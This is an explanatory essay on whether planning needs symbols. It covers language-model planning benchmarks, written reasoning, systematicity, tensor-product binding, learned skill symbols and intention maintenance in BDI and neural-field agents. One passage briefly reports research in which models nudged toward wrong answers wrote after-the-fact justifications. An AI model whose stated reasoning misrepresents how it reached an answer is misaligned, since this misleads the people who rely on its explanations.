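Corrêa and colleagues ran each symbolic planner on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, and it typically solved a task in seconds. The language models needed large clusters of specialised chips, and DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory to run. A language model is also not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or to find a plan when one exists. A checking program can reject invalid plans, but it can't ensure that the model finds a valid one. Symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

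Many researchers now combine language models with symbolic planning. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 turn ordinary descriptions of most classical planning problems into usable PDDL nearly every time. Here the model does part of the programmer's job of describing the world, and a symbolic planner can then solve the problem. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards having a language model write a planner once, which can then solve each task with little further help from the model.

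Language models may also have a more specific weakness. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how open models with up to 27 billion parameters answered 1,040 questions about planning. Two separate abilities explained the answers better than one. The first is checking single steps, such as whether a robot can turn a key now and what would change if it did. The second is judging what is reachable at all and what every successful plan must pass through. Larger model size and written reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The strongest models in the competition tasks must have a way around this, at least in some domains, because checking steps at random would not produce a plan of several hundred steps.

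### Does the form of the words matter?

Scrambling names is a good test of whether a model works only on the form of its tokens. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their tasks with random strings, a change that does not affect a symbolic planner. DeepSeek-R1 then solved 93 tasks instead of 157 and GPT-5 solved 152 instead of 205, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231.

Recalling solutions to familiar puzzles explains little of Gemini's success with scrambled names. Its written reasoning identified four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. With scrambled names, it had a net loss of seven solved tasks across the four domains it identified and the same net loss across the four it did not.

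*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a bigger effect in a model limited to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Renaming everything in Blocksworld reduced the share of its plans that were valid from 67.5% to 40%, although the shortest solutions stayed the same. Gemini could use up to 65,536 tokens for its reasoning and wrote substantially more when the names were scrambled. Perhaps a model can make up for unfamiliar names by working through the rules at length, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

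These models therefore fall between a system that depends on familiar meanings and one that works on form alone. The strongest are now fairly close to the second, at least in the problems they can solve. But a person gave all of them the operators, as with STRIPS. The competition results are evidence that a network can search for a plan using a symbolic description, but they don't show whether it could have planned without one. The rhymes are more relevant to that question, because nobody gave the models a rule that "like a" can lead to "rabbit".

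### Written reasoning as symbols outside the network

The text that a model writes before answering meets most of Newell and Simon's requirements for a symbol system. Words are discrete, their order matters, and they stay in place while the model works on something else. The model can copy an earlier line or write a corrected version. The text's length is limited, but people and computers have limits too. The text lacks a set of fixed rules for turning one line into the next. Instead, a network converts the words to vectors, computes on those, and produces another word.

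A version of GPS can run in this way. In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, Li and Kingsford (2026) instructed language models to write out Newell and Simon's method while solving problems about mixing liquids. Suppose the goal is to fill an empty vessel with five litres of a mixture that is 40% the first liquid. The model writes down the gap between the vessel and the goal, and proposes pouring from the first container. The amount to pour is not yet specified, so finding it becomes a subgoal, and the answer is two litres. The model then lists the new contents of every vessel before looking for the next gap. Li and Kingsford report that this can improve results across several families of models.

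There is a good case that success with written reasoning supports the view that planning needs symbols. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 largely to training for problems that require reasoning. In the corridor puzzle, GPT-5.4 reached seven steps in its hidden activity, while a model that could write easily reached 20. If networks can plan only a few steps ahead internally and have to write out anything longer, then long plans do need symbols, though the symbols are in the written text rather than inside the network.

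This argument doesn't separate the effect of symbols from the other effects of writing. Writing also gives a model more computation, a memory that doesn't fade and, if people train it on written steps, feedback on each step. Xu and colleagues themselves explain the corridor puzzle in terms of feedback, because a network that learns only whether its final answer was right has little to guide it towards a method with many steps. Their explanation fits with the small networks that reached 15 steps without writing, since those networks had learned one step at a time from short puzzles.

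A better test would keep the extra computation but remove the words. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) comes close. Its training method lets a model carry its hidden states several steps forward before it outputs a word, and this improved performance on Sudoku and similar planning tasks compared with ordinary training. So vectors can do at least some of the planning usually done in written steps. The experiments did not test plans anywhere near a thousand steps long, so a defender of symbols can still reasonably say that only words have worked at that length.

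The written reasoning may also not be where the planning happens. Maar and colleagues recall earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote a justification for it. In those cases the answer formed first, in the hidden activity, and the reasoning followed. Huang and colleagues also found a mismatch between hidden activity and written reasoning. A probe on their models' hidden activity correctly classified proposed answers as valid or invalid 66% of the time, while the models' own written judgements were right only 50% of the time. They also gave models files in which to list the states still to explore, the states already visited and the dead ends, much as a symbolic search program would. For seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, this was no better overall than ordinary written reasoning. Having the right symbols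 is evidently not enough, since the network must also use them well.

The model very likely relied on its written reasoning to produce the long competition plans, because no planning found so far in hidden activity comes close to several hundred steps. A direct test would be to change a line of the reasoning, for instance from "the door is locked" to "the door is unlocked", and see whether the model drops the key from its plan.

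Even if the words are essential, this only partly supports the defenders of symbolic planning, who held that rules operating on the form of expressions would do the thinking. In a language model, the expressions are written out in the text, and a network of learned weights determines which one comes next. Newell and Simon could accept the text and the network together as one symbol system, but they would find it harder to say what its rules are.

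## Whether long plans need symbol-like structure

Language models have so far produced their longest plans with the help of written words. *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, gave a general reason to expect something like this. They argued that thinking needs internal symbols that combine as words do, and that connectionism, the view that neural networks are the right model of the mind, could not explain some basic features of thought without them.

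### Swapping the key and the door

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks have representations but objected that these representations had no parts that could be recombined. Thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The second ability follows from the first if the mind builds thoughts from tokens for John, Mary and loving. But if each thought is a single unit in a network, a mind could have one thought and lack the other, and it would be a coincidence that people who can think one can also think the other.

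They made a similar point about reasoning. A network might learn to go from "the key is in room A and the door is locked" to "the door is locked" because training strengthened the link between two units. But that link doesn't depend on the word "and", so the network would need another link for each new pair of facts, while a rule that operates on the form of the expression covers every pair.

A systematic planner that can fetch a key to open a door should also be able to open a door to fetch a key. Suppose the door is closed but unlocked, and the robot wants a cupboard key in room B. The behaviour network had no link from going through the door to taking the key, so someone would have to add one or the robot would have to learn it.

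Symbols make systematic planning possible but don't guarantee it. The operator take(key) from the STRIPS example requires the robot and the key to be in room A, so that planner couldn't take the key from another room. It could if the programmer had used a variable instead of "roomA". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore also have to assume that the mind's rules are general. Some systematic abilities don't come from symbols. The Sokoban network can extend a route across any square because it has shared weights, but these help only when the place changes, not when the means and the end change.

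Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about memory bears more directly on long plans. They argue that adding memory to a computer leaves its program unchanged, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself. People also do better at long problems with pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge is separate from the memory they use to apply it. A language model gains such memory by writing out its reasoning, though Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that it writes in words, which are symbols.

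### Binding roles to fillers

Paul Smolensky set out to answer this attack. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) divides a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them, and gives each a vector. To bind a filler v to a role w, the network multiplies every number in v by every number in w. If v has n numbers and w has m, the result, written v ⊗ w, has n × m numbers. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings.

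For example, let the key be (1, 2) and the door (3, 1). Let the role of means be (1, 1) and the role of end be (1, −1).

| Plan | Means | End | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch the key to open the door | key: (1, 1, 2, 2) | door: (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| open the door to fetch the key | door: (3, 3, 1, 1) | key: (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sums differ, whereas plain addition would give (4, 3) both times. The network can also recover the parts from each sum. To find the means in the first plan, it multiplies each pair of numbers in the sum by the role vector (1, 1), adds the two products and halves the result. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the means is (1, 2), the key. The same procedure with (1, −1) gives (3, 1), the door.

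Role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles. If a third role, (1, 0), holds a package with the vector (0, 1), the sum becomes (4, −2, 4, 1), and the network now decodes the means as (1, 2.5). This no longer matches the key exactly, but it is still closer to the key than to the door or the package. Smolensky describes this as graceful saturation. A plan of 1,000 steps with one role per step therefore needs role vectors of at least 1,000 numbers if every step is to be exactly recoverable. Subgoals within subgoals need more numbers still, since each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation again. With ten numbers in every vector, a filler three roles deep takes 10,000.

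### The charge of mere implementation

Smolensky uses vectors to answer the complaint that networks cannot have combinable parts. Critics reply that he has only built a symbol system out of vectors. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents this objection as a dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism cannot explain why thought is systematic, it is inadequate as a theory of how the mind is organised. If it explains this by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one.

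Smolensky thought a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be as brittle as the program itself, so he proposed one that operates on the whole pattern at once, satisfying many soft constraints in parallel. In his view, symbolic rules only approximate what such a network does. A symbolic planner given (4, −2, 3, 1) would extract the key, look up what keys do and apply a rule. Smolensky's network could turn the four numbers into the next action without extracting the key.

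A part of a representation can evidently affect behaviour without having its own location in that representation. A defender of symbols might object that the sentence "the key opens the door" cannot exist without the word "key", whereas no part of (4, −2, 3, 1) is the key, so the key is absent and cannot cause anything. McCoy and colleagues weakened this objection by editing one element of a sentence inside a network, which changed the network's behaviour accordingly.

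Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several models that were supposed to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and found it generally unclear whether they did. Chater and Oaksford seem to be right about structure, because both sides can accept vectors with parts, and the dispute is then about the processes that use them.

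### Symbols made from skills

A narrower question is what a robot has to represent in order to judge plans made from skills it already has. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, answer it with a proof. A skill here is a control program, such as one for picking up a key, that can start in some states of the world and not in others. A state consists of all the low-level values, such as positions and joint angles. Three definitions are enough:

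- A symbol is the name of a test, and of the set Z of states that pass it.
- The precondition of a skill o is the symbol for its start set I(o), the states in which the skill can start.
- The image of a set of states X under o is the set of all states where the robot might end up: Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}.

To check a plan o₁, …, oₙ from a set of possible starting states Z₀, the robot computes Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), Z₂ = Im(Z₁, o₂) and so on. The plan is certain to be executable if and only if each set lies inside the start set of the next skill (Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ I(oᵢ) for every i). The goal counts as a final skill that can run only in goal states.

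Suppose x is the robot's distance in metres from the far wall of room A, and h is 1 if the robot holds the key and 0 if it doesn't. The robot is somewhere between 1 and 3 metres from the wall, without the key. It can start the skill "take" anywhere in the room. In the skill "unlock", the robot first finds a painted line near the far wall, then follows the line to the door.

| Set | Position | Key |
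|---|---|---|
| Z₀, where the robot may be now | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | h = 0 |
| start set of "take" | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 | h = 0 |
| Z₁, where "take" may leave the robot | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | h = 1 |
| start set of "unlock" | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | h = 1 |

Z₀ lies inside the start set of "take", and Z₁ lies inside that of "unlock", so the plan "take, unlock" will work. The plan "unlock, take" fails at the first step because h is 0. Suppose worn wheels sometimes leave the robot up to 1.25 metres from the wall after it takes the key. Z₁ then lies only partly inside the start set of "unlock", so "take, unlock" fails the test even though it usually works. Andersen and Konidaris (2017) describe a probabilistic version in *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations*. If every position up to 1.25 metres is equally likely, "unlock" can start 80% of the time. Long plans need reliable skills whatever format the planner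 uses, because the chances of success multiply along the plan. A plan of twenty skills that each work 95% of the time works only 36% of the time.

In this example, "take" ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. If all the skills are like that, the robot can work out in advance which skills can follow which and store the answers as links between their names. It can then discard the tests and plan by following the links. Konidaris and colleagues call reasoning symbolic when it uses only the names in this way.

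Such names can also shorten a plan. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. The robot starts with five motor skills, merges two that always occur together, and finally combines everything into one skill that moves the apple to the other box. A task that required a long plan with the original skills then takes a single step, and the robot needs only two symbols, one for the apple being in each box.

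### A robot that found its own symbols

Konidaris and colleagues also tested the method on a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. They supplied the skills, and the robot learned the symbols from camera data, map locations and joint angles. The researchers could interpret one symbol, labeled "symbol8", as meaning that the cooler was open. The robot had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, because the bottle had to be there if it was in neither the cooler nor the gripper.

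A standard planner used these symbols to find a plan in 5 milliseconds. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle there, since it could not open the cupboard with the bottle in its gripper. It drove to the cupboard and switched off a light whose glare would have stopped it from seeing the markers inside. It did this before opening the cupboard because the open door would have blocked the switch. It then opened the cupboard and went back for the bottle. This is clear means-ends planning with symbols that no programmer wrote, though Konidaris and colleagues call the demonstration very limited, with few skills and an environment they had simplified.

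### What the proof requires

The proof shows that preconditions and images are sufficient for judging any plan made from the skills. Konidaris and colleagues say they are also necessary, because any other correct test must express the same conditions. But the same researchers had conceded in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (2014) that in some environments a different test always gives the same answers. They argued that the conditions were still necessary because someone could always construct another environment in which that test is wrong. A robot that works in one building, and needs one good plan rather than a way to judge every possible plan, could do without some of these conditions.

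Even where the conditions are necessary, they concern which distinctions a planner has to make, not how it represents them. A network could represent a start set as a region of its latent space. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, proved that a continuous vector is enough for accurate planning if it contains the information needed to predict what each skill will do and whether it can start. They also proved that a finite set of discrete states is enough only if the result of each skill doesn't depend on where it started. "Drive to the far wall" has this property, but "roll forward one metre" does not. Splitting a skill into several cases can sometimes restore this property. Discrete symbols are therefore a special case, suited to skills that end in much the same way each time.

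The symbols in the proof also have less structure than Newell and Simon's. They designate something, since the robot can run the test that each one names, and the planner can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". But "symbol12", which means that the bottle is in the cooler, has no part that stands for the bottle. A robot that had learned to move the bottle would have to learn again from scratch to move a jar. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge this and leave symbols with replaceable parts to later work. Their robot therefore plans several steps ahead without the systematic abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only symbols could explain. The proof supports the claim that an agent needs categories that fit its skills, which is much weaker than the claim that it needs a language of thought.

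### An agent with adjustable symbols

In *Symbolism and enactivism*, Worgan and Damper tried to settle part of the dispute by experiment. Their simulated agent lived on a 35-by-35 grid whose cells switched between alive and dead according to fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent had to raise the share of living cells from 20% to 35%, or lower it to 5%, by moving around and switching nearby cells.

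The researchers varied how many symbols the agent could store (0 to 100), what share of these it had from the start, and how many steps ahead it predicted (0 to 20). Each symbol recorded how the density of living cells had changed, sometimes together with the action the agent had taken. To supply innate symbols, they let an agent fill its memory in one world and then restarted it in another of the same kind. A purely reactive agent, which had no symbols and made no predictions, moved towards crowded or empty areas and switched the cells there.

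The reactive agent did as well as the planners. An agent that had to learn its symbols did worse between steps 50 and 225 (a difference that was only marginally significant, P = 0.07) and then caught up. Memory size had no visible effect. Innate symbols made the agent's predictions less accurate and its performance slightly worse.

Looking further ahead made the agent perform worse when densities were rounded to three decimal places, the default, but better when they were rounded to one. At nine decimal places, looking further ahead seemed to hurt, probably because records that precise hardly ever matched a new situation and the agent fell back on random actions. A planner may therefore do better with rough categories than with exact records, which fits the idea that symbols are useful because they group situations together.

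The experiment is less informative about whether planning needs symbols. The task has nothing like a key in it, since an agent that reacts to the nearby cells already does the right thing. The symbols are stored measurements, with no parts to recombine. Every agent that planned used symbols, so there was no symbol-free planner for comparison. Worgan and Damper also warn that the grid's own changes were often much larger than the agent's, and that their results may not carry over to other settings.

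### Plans in a motor format

Human movement provides a better candidate for planning without sentence-like symbols. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue that the states that control movement represent outcomes as well as muscle contractions. Some signs of motor activity stay the same whether an animal or person grasps an object with ordinary pliers, which grip when the hand closes, or with reverse pliers, which grip when the hand opens. Other signs differ between identical grasps, depending on whether the object will be eaten or put down. The motor system also prepares for later steps. For example, the best grip on a heavy frying pan depends on whether the cook is about to carry it or empty it.

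These states nevertheless seem to have a different format from sentences. A map and a list of directions can describe the same route, but some tasks, such as reversing the route, are easier with one than the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia use such differences to identify formats in the mind. People who judge whether a rotated picture shows a left or a right hand make more mistakes when the position would be awkward for a real hand. They show no such effect with rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, can do both tasks but don't show the effect with hands. Since both groups see the same pictures, the content of the task cannot easily explain why only one group shows the effect.

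Intentions, by contrast, have to fit with beliefs and other intentions, and they can be very unspecific. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having chosen which ones. It is hard to see how a representation made for controlling limbs could express that. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, likewise hold that intentions for the more distant future must be sentence-like, because an agent has to keep them consistent with everything else it believes and wants.

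If both views are right, an intention in one format must somehow direct movement in the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia imagine a person strapped to a spinning wheel who decides to pull a lever. The motor system then prepares to grasp that same lever, which can't be an accident. Some process might translate intentions into motor terms, but they think nothing is known about such a process. They propose instead that an intention can have content something like "Do that!", which points to a motor representation as the instruction "Follow this route!" points to a line on a map.

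Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, endorses Mylopoulos and Pacherie's objection to the view that intentions defer to the motor system by pointing to motor representations. To point to the right one, the agent must already know which one matches the intention, and that seems to require the missing translation between propositional and motor formats. Shepherd also cites experiments in which people steered a cursor that moved at 45 degrees to their hand. Once they knew about this, they corrected their aim immediately, but their motor systems kept adapting and pulled them off target again until, with enough practice, they learned to counteract the drift. An intention that merely deferred to the motor system could not override it in this way. Shepherd proposes that intentions can take either format, and that intentions about what to do now sometimes take both.

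For a robot, the problem is easier. In the system that Konidaris and colleagues built, a plan contains the name of a skill, and that name starts the control program, so the plan doesn't have to specify how hard to grip. The plan can identify the right skill because the robot learned its symbols from the sets of states in which each skill starts and ends. Separating plans from skills in this way supports long plans well, but it doesn't settle the format of the upper level. A robot that only fetches particular packages, for example, may never need to represent a general description such as "any seven bridges".

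### Telling an implementation from an alternative

One test is to train an agent only on tasks where it fetches keys to open doors, then ask it to open a door to fetch a key. If it has learned links between particular situations, it should fail, or succeed only when the new task resembles an old one. Both a symbol system with general rules and a network that uses Smolensky's bindings as he does should succeed, so the test can't distinguish between them. Scrambling the names in a planning problem has the same limitation.

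Researchers could also edit the plan inside the network, replacing the key with a crowbar as the means of opening the door. If the agent then went to the crowbar and later tried to lever the door open instead of turning something in the lock, this would show that the network plans with recombinable parts, though not that it applies rules to them.

Small changes to the situation are more revealing. A planner that uses only the name of a set has to treat all the states in that set alike, so moving the robot ten centimetres within the start set of "unlock" should not change its choice of plan. If the planner's preference shifts gradually as the robot approaches the edge of the set, the planner is using more than the name. The researchers would have to measure the choice of plan rather than the robot's movements, since any motor controller responds to a ten-centimetre change in position.

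The most direct test would replace the network's own process with an explicit rule. After each step, researchers would read the roles and fillers from the network, use the rule to compute what should come next, turn the result back into a vector and let the network continue from there. If the network then behaved as before, including its mistakes, the rule would describe what it does, and it would be fair to call the network an implemented symbol system. If the replacement worked in ordinary cases but removed, say, a tendency to confuse similar keys, the rule would be only the approximation that Smolensky expected. Long plans would make this test stricter, because a rule that matched the network on 99% of steps would reproduce a whole 100-step plan only about 37% of the time.

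## How an intention is held, protected and dropped

Even if a planner finds a good way to fetch the package, the robot may never fetch it. It might be diverted by cups, as the behaviour network was, replace its plan every few seconds, or keep looking for the key after somebody has opened the door. Most work on preventing these failures goes back to Bratman (1987), who treated intentions as elements of partial plans that organise a person's activities over time.

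### What an intention does

Suppose a woman who lives near Washington decides to go to New York to see a musical. Cariani uses a case like this in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* to explain Bratman's account. The decision settles how she will spend the weekend, so she stops comparing the musical with other options. It raises new questions about trains and hotels. It also rules out conflicting plans, so she doesn't seriously consider a dinner in Washington that evening, however pleasant it would be.

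Her intention also makes her less likely to reopen the question, but she may do so if one of her favourite artists announces a concert in Washington for the same evening. Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it. Reconsidering means reopening the question, and she might do that and still choose the musical. If she changes her mind, she revises the intention and has to cancel the hotel as well.

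Bratman's article *The Stability of Intentions* connects two of these roles with two demands on plans, means-end coherence and consistency. Means-end coherence allows a plan to be sketchy, but the agent must fill in the means at least as far as it believes the plan now requires. Consistency turns existing intentions into a "filter of admissibility" for new options. In an example from Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*, someone who has only one egg and intends to boil it can't reasonably also intend to make an omelette with it, although they can reasonably want both.

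Agents hold on to intentions because thinking takes time. An agent with unlimited computing power could weigh every option again at every moment and would have little need to settle questions in advance. Bratman also thought that people seldom decide whether to reconsider an intention. They habitually notice some things and ignore others, and keeping an intention without reconsidering it is reasonable if those habits are reasonable.

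### Desires and predictions

A student has an essay due in the morning. He would love to watch a film tonight, intends to finish the essay, and expects from experience to fall asleep at his desk at about two. All three states concern what he will do tonight, and he may be surest that he will fall asleep. But only the intention leads him to look for books, brew coffee and turn down an invitation. His desire to watch the film can last all night without leading to any action. He does nothing to make himself fall asleep, and if he is still awake at three, he has not failed at anything.

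A robot also needs to distinguish the results it intends from side effects it only predicts, and a world model does not make that distinction. The model may predict that fetching the package will leave the package in room A and the battery nearly flat. If the battery is still half full after the delivery, the robot should not drive in circles to drain it, so something besides the prediction has to mark the delivery as the result to pursue. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) describes someone who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee. The same arm movement reaches for the book and spills the coffee, but the person intends only the reach.

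### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque defined commitment in 1990 by stating when an agent may give up. In their logic, an agent has a persistent goal that p (for example, that the package is in room A) if:

- the agent has the goal that p will be true at some later time;
- the agent believes that p is not true now;
- the agent will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

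An intention to do something is then, roughly, a persistent goal of having done it, where the agent believed just beforehand that it was about to do so. The belief requirement excludes lucky accidents, such as turning on a light by backing into the switch.

At the locked door, the robot has no reason to believe that the package has arrived or that it never will, so it keeps the goal and looks for another way in. If a passer-by brings the package, it stops. Because the conditions concern the robot's beliefs, a faulty sensor that reports a delivery would also make it drop the goal. The definition commits the robot only to the goal, so it can use a crowbar instead of the key without breaking its commitment.

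Taken literally, the definition makes the robot too stubborn. If the owner cancels the order, the robot carries on, because the package is not yet in room A and could still get there. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allowed an agent to hold a goal for a background reason and to drop the goal when it no longer believes the reason. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) recount in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* that later work on such agents distinguished several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops when success looks impossible, and an open-minded agent stops when it no longer has the goal.

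### The belief-desire-intention loop

Such definitions say when an agent may stop, but a program also needs to know what to do next. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, had already sketched a suitable design, which became a model for belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its intentions arranged into plans, and a plan library, which is a catalogue of recipes for reaching particular results. Simplified, it repeats this loop:

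1. It updates its beliefs from what it perceives.
2. It finds a gap in its current plan and looks in the library for recipes that could fill it.
3. A filter discards options that conflict with existing intentions.
4. The agent weighs the remaining options, and the one it chooses becomes a new intention.
5. It carries out whatever step is ready.

For the robot, the gap is the locked door, and the library contains a recipe for locked doors, which is to find the key and turn it. A programmer wrote that recipe, just as programmers wrote the STRIPS operators. If the robot sees a cup on its way to the key, the filter rules out picking it up because the robot needs its gripper for the package, so the robot spends no time comparing the cup with the package.

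A filter that never made exceptions would keep the robot fetching packages during a fire. Another component, the filter override, therefore picks out options worth weighing despite the conflict, but does not adopt them. Cariani stresses that this check must take much less computation than the weighing itself, since otherwise the agent might as well reconsider everything all the time. With so little computation, the check is bound to make mistakes.

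Cariani illustrates this with an experiment by Pollack and Ringuette in Tileworld, a grid where an agent pushes tiles into holes for points while new holes keep appearing. For a hole that needs one tile, the agent can estimate a "likely value" by dividing the points by the sum of its own distance from the hole and twice the tile's distance from the hole. The override uses only the points. It lets a new hole through if that hole is worth more than the current one by some threshold, which is 5 points in this example:

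| Hole | Points | Agent's distance | Tile's distance | Likely value | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| current | 60 | 5 | 5 | 60/15 = 4 | |
| distant | 70 | 20 | 15 | 70/50 = 1.4 | lets it through |
| nearby | 62 | 2 | 1 | 62/4 = 15.5 | ignores it |

The agent stops to think about the distant hole and rejects it, but never considers the nearby one, which is almost four times as good as its current target. With a lower threshold, the agent would consider the nearby hole but would also stop to think more often.

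Kinny and Georgeff tested cruder rules, based only on elapsed time, and found that the right amount of commitment depended on how fast the world changed. Agents that always finished what they had started did better when it changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, but agents that reconsidered at every clock tick did best when it changed very fast.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option has enough value on a dimension that takes almost no effort to assess. The nearby hole would then prompt reconsideration if closeness were one of these dimensions. A robot could also respond to a fire alarm without first estimating the overall value of leaving the building. The proposal is more general than a rule about points, but a person or a learning process still has to determine which dimensions matter and how much value is enough.

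### An intention as a peak of activity

None of these roles obviously requires an intention to be a symbolic expression. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, built a simulated robot that holds its intentions in patterns of neural activity. Their basic component is a neural field, in which each position x stands for a value of something continuous, such as a place along a corridor or a hue. The activation u at each position changes over time t according to this equation:

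τ u̇(x, t) = −u(x, t) + h + Σᵢ sᵢ(x, t) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′

- u̇ is the rate at which the activation changes, and τ sets how slowly this happens.
- −u makes the activation settle, so that small disturbances die away.
- h is the resting level. It is below zero, which keeps the field silent when it has no input.
- The terms sᵢ are inputs from sensors and other fields.
- The integral adds up the influence of all positions x′ in the field. The function σ is near 0 for activation well below zero and near 1 for activation well above it, so only active positions have much influence. The function ω makes that influence excitatory at short distances and inhibitory at long ones.

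When input pushes one place above the threshold, that place and its neighbours excite each other and suppress the rest of the field, which produces a peak. If the mutual excitation is strong enough, the peak remains after the input has gone.

A single unit with h = −5 can show how this works. Suppose the unit excites itself with a strength of 8 whenever it is above zero, and the threshold is a sharp step. Without input, the unit can stay at −5 (off) or at −5 + 8 = 3 (on). An input greater than 5 switches it on, and it stays on at 3 after the input stops. A distraction that subtracts 2 lowers it only to 1, so it stays on. A signal that subtracts 4 takes it below zero, which ends the self-excitation, and the unit returns to −5 once the signal stops.

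This is a very simple form of commitment, since the state persists without continued input and small disturbances do not end it. Other intentions in the robot last only as long as a higher-level intention supplies them with input.

A second field, which represents the condition of satisfaction, ends the intention once it has been fulfilled. Suppose the robot intends to drive to the door, 4 metres from the far wall. The peak at 4 in the intention field sends input to position 4 in the second field, but too little to form a peak there. When the robot stops, its position sensor adds input at the robot's actual location. If that is also 4, the combined input forms a peak, which inhibits the intention. The second field then loses the intention's input, and its own peak disappears. If the robot has stopped at 2 metres, the inputs don't overlap and the intention stays active.

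A corresponding failure signal, the condition of dissatisfaction, ends an intention if the robot does not succeed in time or perceives a mismatch. Cohen and Levesque's agent could also drop an intention after success or failure, but it gave up only if it believed it would never succeed, whereas the robot can give up because time has run out.

### The painting robot

The robot in Tekülve and Schöner's *A neural dynamic network drives an intentional agent that autonomously learns beliefs* (2020) picks up paint from buckets and applies it to cubes. Colours in its world mix by arbitrary rules, and it learns each rule from a single experience. In one reported case, purple paint turned a blue cube yellow, and a previously unused "belief node" formed links to three "concept nodes": purple as the paint, blue as the original surface and yellow as the result.

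When the robot later had yellow as its goal, that colour activated the rules that lead to yellow. These rules competed, and the winning rule's links determined which paint and which cube the robot looked for. If a rule predicts the wrong result, the robot deactivates it but never erases it, and can learn a new rule alongside it.

In one of the 2024 simulations, the robot's intention to paint stayed active through two failed steps. The robot remembered where a yellow bucket was, drove there and collected paint. It then tried to recall a cube of the colour it needed, but it had never stored one in memory, so the attempt to recall one ended. The robot explored and found an object of the right colour, but this was a bucket. It explored again until it found a suitable cube, and painted it.

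The robot's reasoning from ends to means is much more limited. It selects a paint and a cube to produce a target colour, but its designers built in the sequence of collecting paint and then applying it. Only one learned rule can be active at a time, and nothing in the design would lead the robot to apply a first coat because it needs that colour under the second. The designers also set the colour categories by hand and gave the robot its goals, which they describe as "entirely trivial and static". The robot is therefore a better model of how an agent keeps and ends an intention than of how it forms one.

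### Are the concept nodes symbols?

The concept nodes are discrete, and Tekülve and Schöner call the beliefs made from them propositional. The robot has 24 concept nodes, one for each of eight colours in each of three roles. It can represent any of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 rules if it has enough belief nodes, and it can distinguish blue paint on a yellow cube from yellow paint on a blue one. This gives it a little of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

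In this robot's network, yellow as a paint and yellow as a result are separate nodes, each linked to the yellow range of its own colour field, whereas the token "key" can occur in both IN(key, roomA) and HOLDING(key). *Intentional architecture*, a set of lecture slides on the same robot, explains that the peak determines what a state is about, while where the active population is in the network determines whether the state is, say, a memory or a desire. A BDI program can copy an expression from its desires to its intentions, but this network needs a connection between two fields.

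The design also doesn't let one belief form part of another, so the nodes are closer to grounded categories with fixed places than to symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. The intention to drive somewhere doesn't need the nodes to specify its destination, which is represented as a peak on a continuous line.

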